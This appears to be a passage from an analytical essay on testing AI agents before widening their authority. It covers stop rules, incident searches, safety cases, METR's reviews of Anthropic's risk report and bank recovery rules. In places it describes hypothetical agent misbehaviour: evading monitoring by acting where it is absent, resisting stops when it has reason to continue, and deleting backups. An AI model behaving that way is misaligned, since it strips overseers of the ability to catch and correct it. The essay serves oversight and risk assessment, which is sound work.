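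A trial also has to look for harm that nobody has reported. Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how hard this can be. The company first searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three incidents. In August, a fourth incident, from January, turned up in a set of records that the search had missed, which also involved internet access. The company then screened about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, but found no others as serious. If the fourth incident had happened in a trial that ended in February, the trial would have appeared free of incidents for months.

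The shop should therefore wait before counting the results, and check a random sample of tasks from both groups equally carefully. If it checks 300 tasks from a group and finds no unreported mistakes, the upper limit on their rate is 1% by the 3/n rule. The shop should count customers' wasted time and staff hours spent on repairs, as well as money.

The shop should write down the rule for narrowing the agent's authority again before the trial starts, when nobody has a success to defend. For example, if it expects misbehaviour in 1% of tasks, it could return to the old limit as soon as the agent misbehaves in ten tasks of any planned block of 500. An agent with a true rate of 1% would trigger this rule by chance in about 3% of blocks, while one that misbehaves three times as often would trigger it in about 93%. A single failed stop or deleted backup should also be enough to restore the old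 limit.

### What companies test now

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 86 surveyed systems in use or in a pilot, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. About three quarters of teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system in use.

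Some existing practices are close to what a staged trial needs. Teams that run A/B tests could use them to compare harm as well as quality. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they released agents to their own employees first, because errors there did less damage and more people could watch. But good results on ordinary work don't show that anyone could stop the agent or repair what it did. The study's sample leaned towards the researchers' own contacts, and agents now work for much longer without a person than most of those in the study did.

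Pan and colleagues also found that new models could break an agent's workflow, so some teams kept old models running beside the new ones. Leach recommends that companies treat a provider's change to a model as a change to their own live systems, with a new evaluation and, for high-impact uses, a new approval. A company can do this only if the provider announces the change, so he suggests that the contract require notice.

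### Safety cases and the review by METR

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), an early document of this kind for AI, found a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

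Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats. For most reversible threats inside the company, it argues that a misbehaving model would probably make many attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors its models, and that the company would notice at least one and respond. If monitoring has a 30% chance of catching each attempt, for instance, the chance of catching at least one of ten is 97%. But if a single attempt does permanent damage, the chance of catching it is only 30%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which may not hold because a model that has learned where monitoring is absent could make all ten attempts there.

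METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

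This kind of evidence gives little support for wider delegation. The argument that an agent is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe weakens as models become more capable, however good the recovery measures are. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

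METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review came out in November and concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning threshold has the same purpose as the shop's rule for narrowing authority, and it works only if people can agree on whether a model has crossed it.

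### Recovery tests for banks

UK banks already have to show that they can recover from failures. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2022), which supervises banks and insurers, makes each firm set a board-approved "impact tolerance" for every important service, meaning the most disruption it could tolerate. The firm must assume that a failure has already happened, however unlikely, and show that it can stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. According to UK Finance's *Navigating the road to operational resilience*, firms had until March 2025 to show that they could meet their tolerances.

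The regulator's reasons apply to agents too. It wants firms to plan on the assumption that failures will occur, and it worries that firms may overlook the public interest when deciding how much to spend on resilience. The online shop would also have an incentive to spend too little if its customers bore most of the loss.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022) addresses the same subject, requiring financial firms to test their recovery plans at least once a year and after any substantive change to systems that support critical functions (reproduced in Advisera's *Article 11*). If a bank's agent supports such a function, a new model would arguably count as a substantive change. A more detailed technical standard, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of the ICT business continuity plans*, requires most firms to practise switching to their backups and to design tests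 that challenge the plan's assumptions.

An annual test is useful for finding faults and giving staff practice, but it can't establish a failure rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, one clean test rules out only failure rates above 95%. The rules also focus on keeping services running, and an agent can merge the wrong customers' records without interrupting any service. A company that borrowed impact tolerances would need to set them in wrong records or lost money as well as hours. The shop might decide, for example, that it could cope with 400 wrong merges, and then test whether it could always halt the agent before the 401st.

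### Results that should count against wider delegation

The shop should decide before testing which results would change its mind. These would be good reasons to leave the agent's authority as it is, or to reduce it:

| Result | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| More failed or late stops than the plan allows | The expected loss may exceed the benefit |
| The agent stops less often when it has a reason to continue | Ordinary drills overstate how well the stop works |
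| A tester with the agent's access can delete a backup | The agent could make its own mistakes permanent |
| Restoration removes the errors but loses later work | Each recovery does new harm |
| Staff with better recovery tools check less and miss more | The tools may increase total harm |
| Harm per task falls but total harm rises | The extra work has cancelled the improvement |

The last result doesn't rule out wider delegation, because more useful work may justify some extra harm. But it means the shop can no longer argue that better recovery has made its customers safer.

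For some harms, no amount of recovery evidence is enough to justify wider delegation. Nobody can restore a life, make strangers forget a patient's diagnosis, or recall a dangerous virus or a downloadable AI model once copies have spread. Recovery evidence is also insufficient for damage that destroys the means of recovery or costs more than the company and its insurers could pay. A perfect record of stopping the agent and restoring files is irrelevant if such harm is complete before anyone can react.

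Delegation then has to rest on evidence that the agent won't take the action, which can require a very large number of tasks. For the $20 task with a possible loss of $100,000, the shop would need about 15,000 tasks without misbehaviour to support the required limit of one in 5,000. If the possible loss were $100 million, it would need about 15 million, all with the same model and under the same conditions. The shop could instead remove the agent's access to the action in an afternoon.
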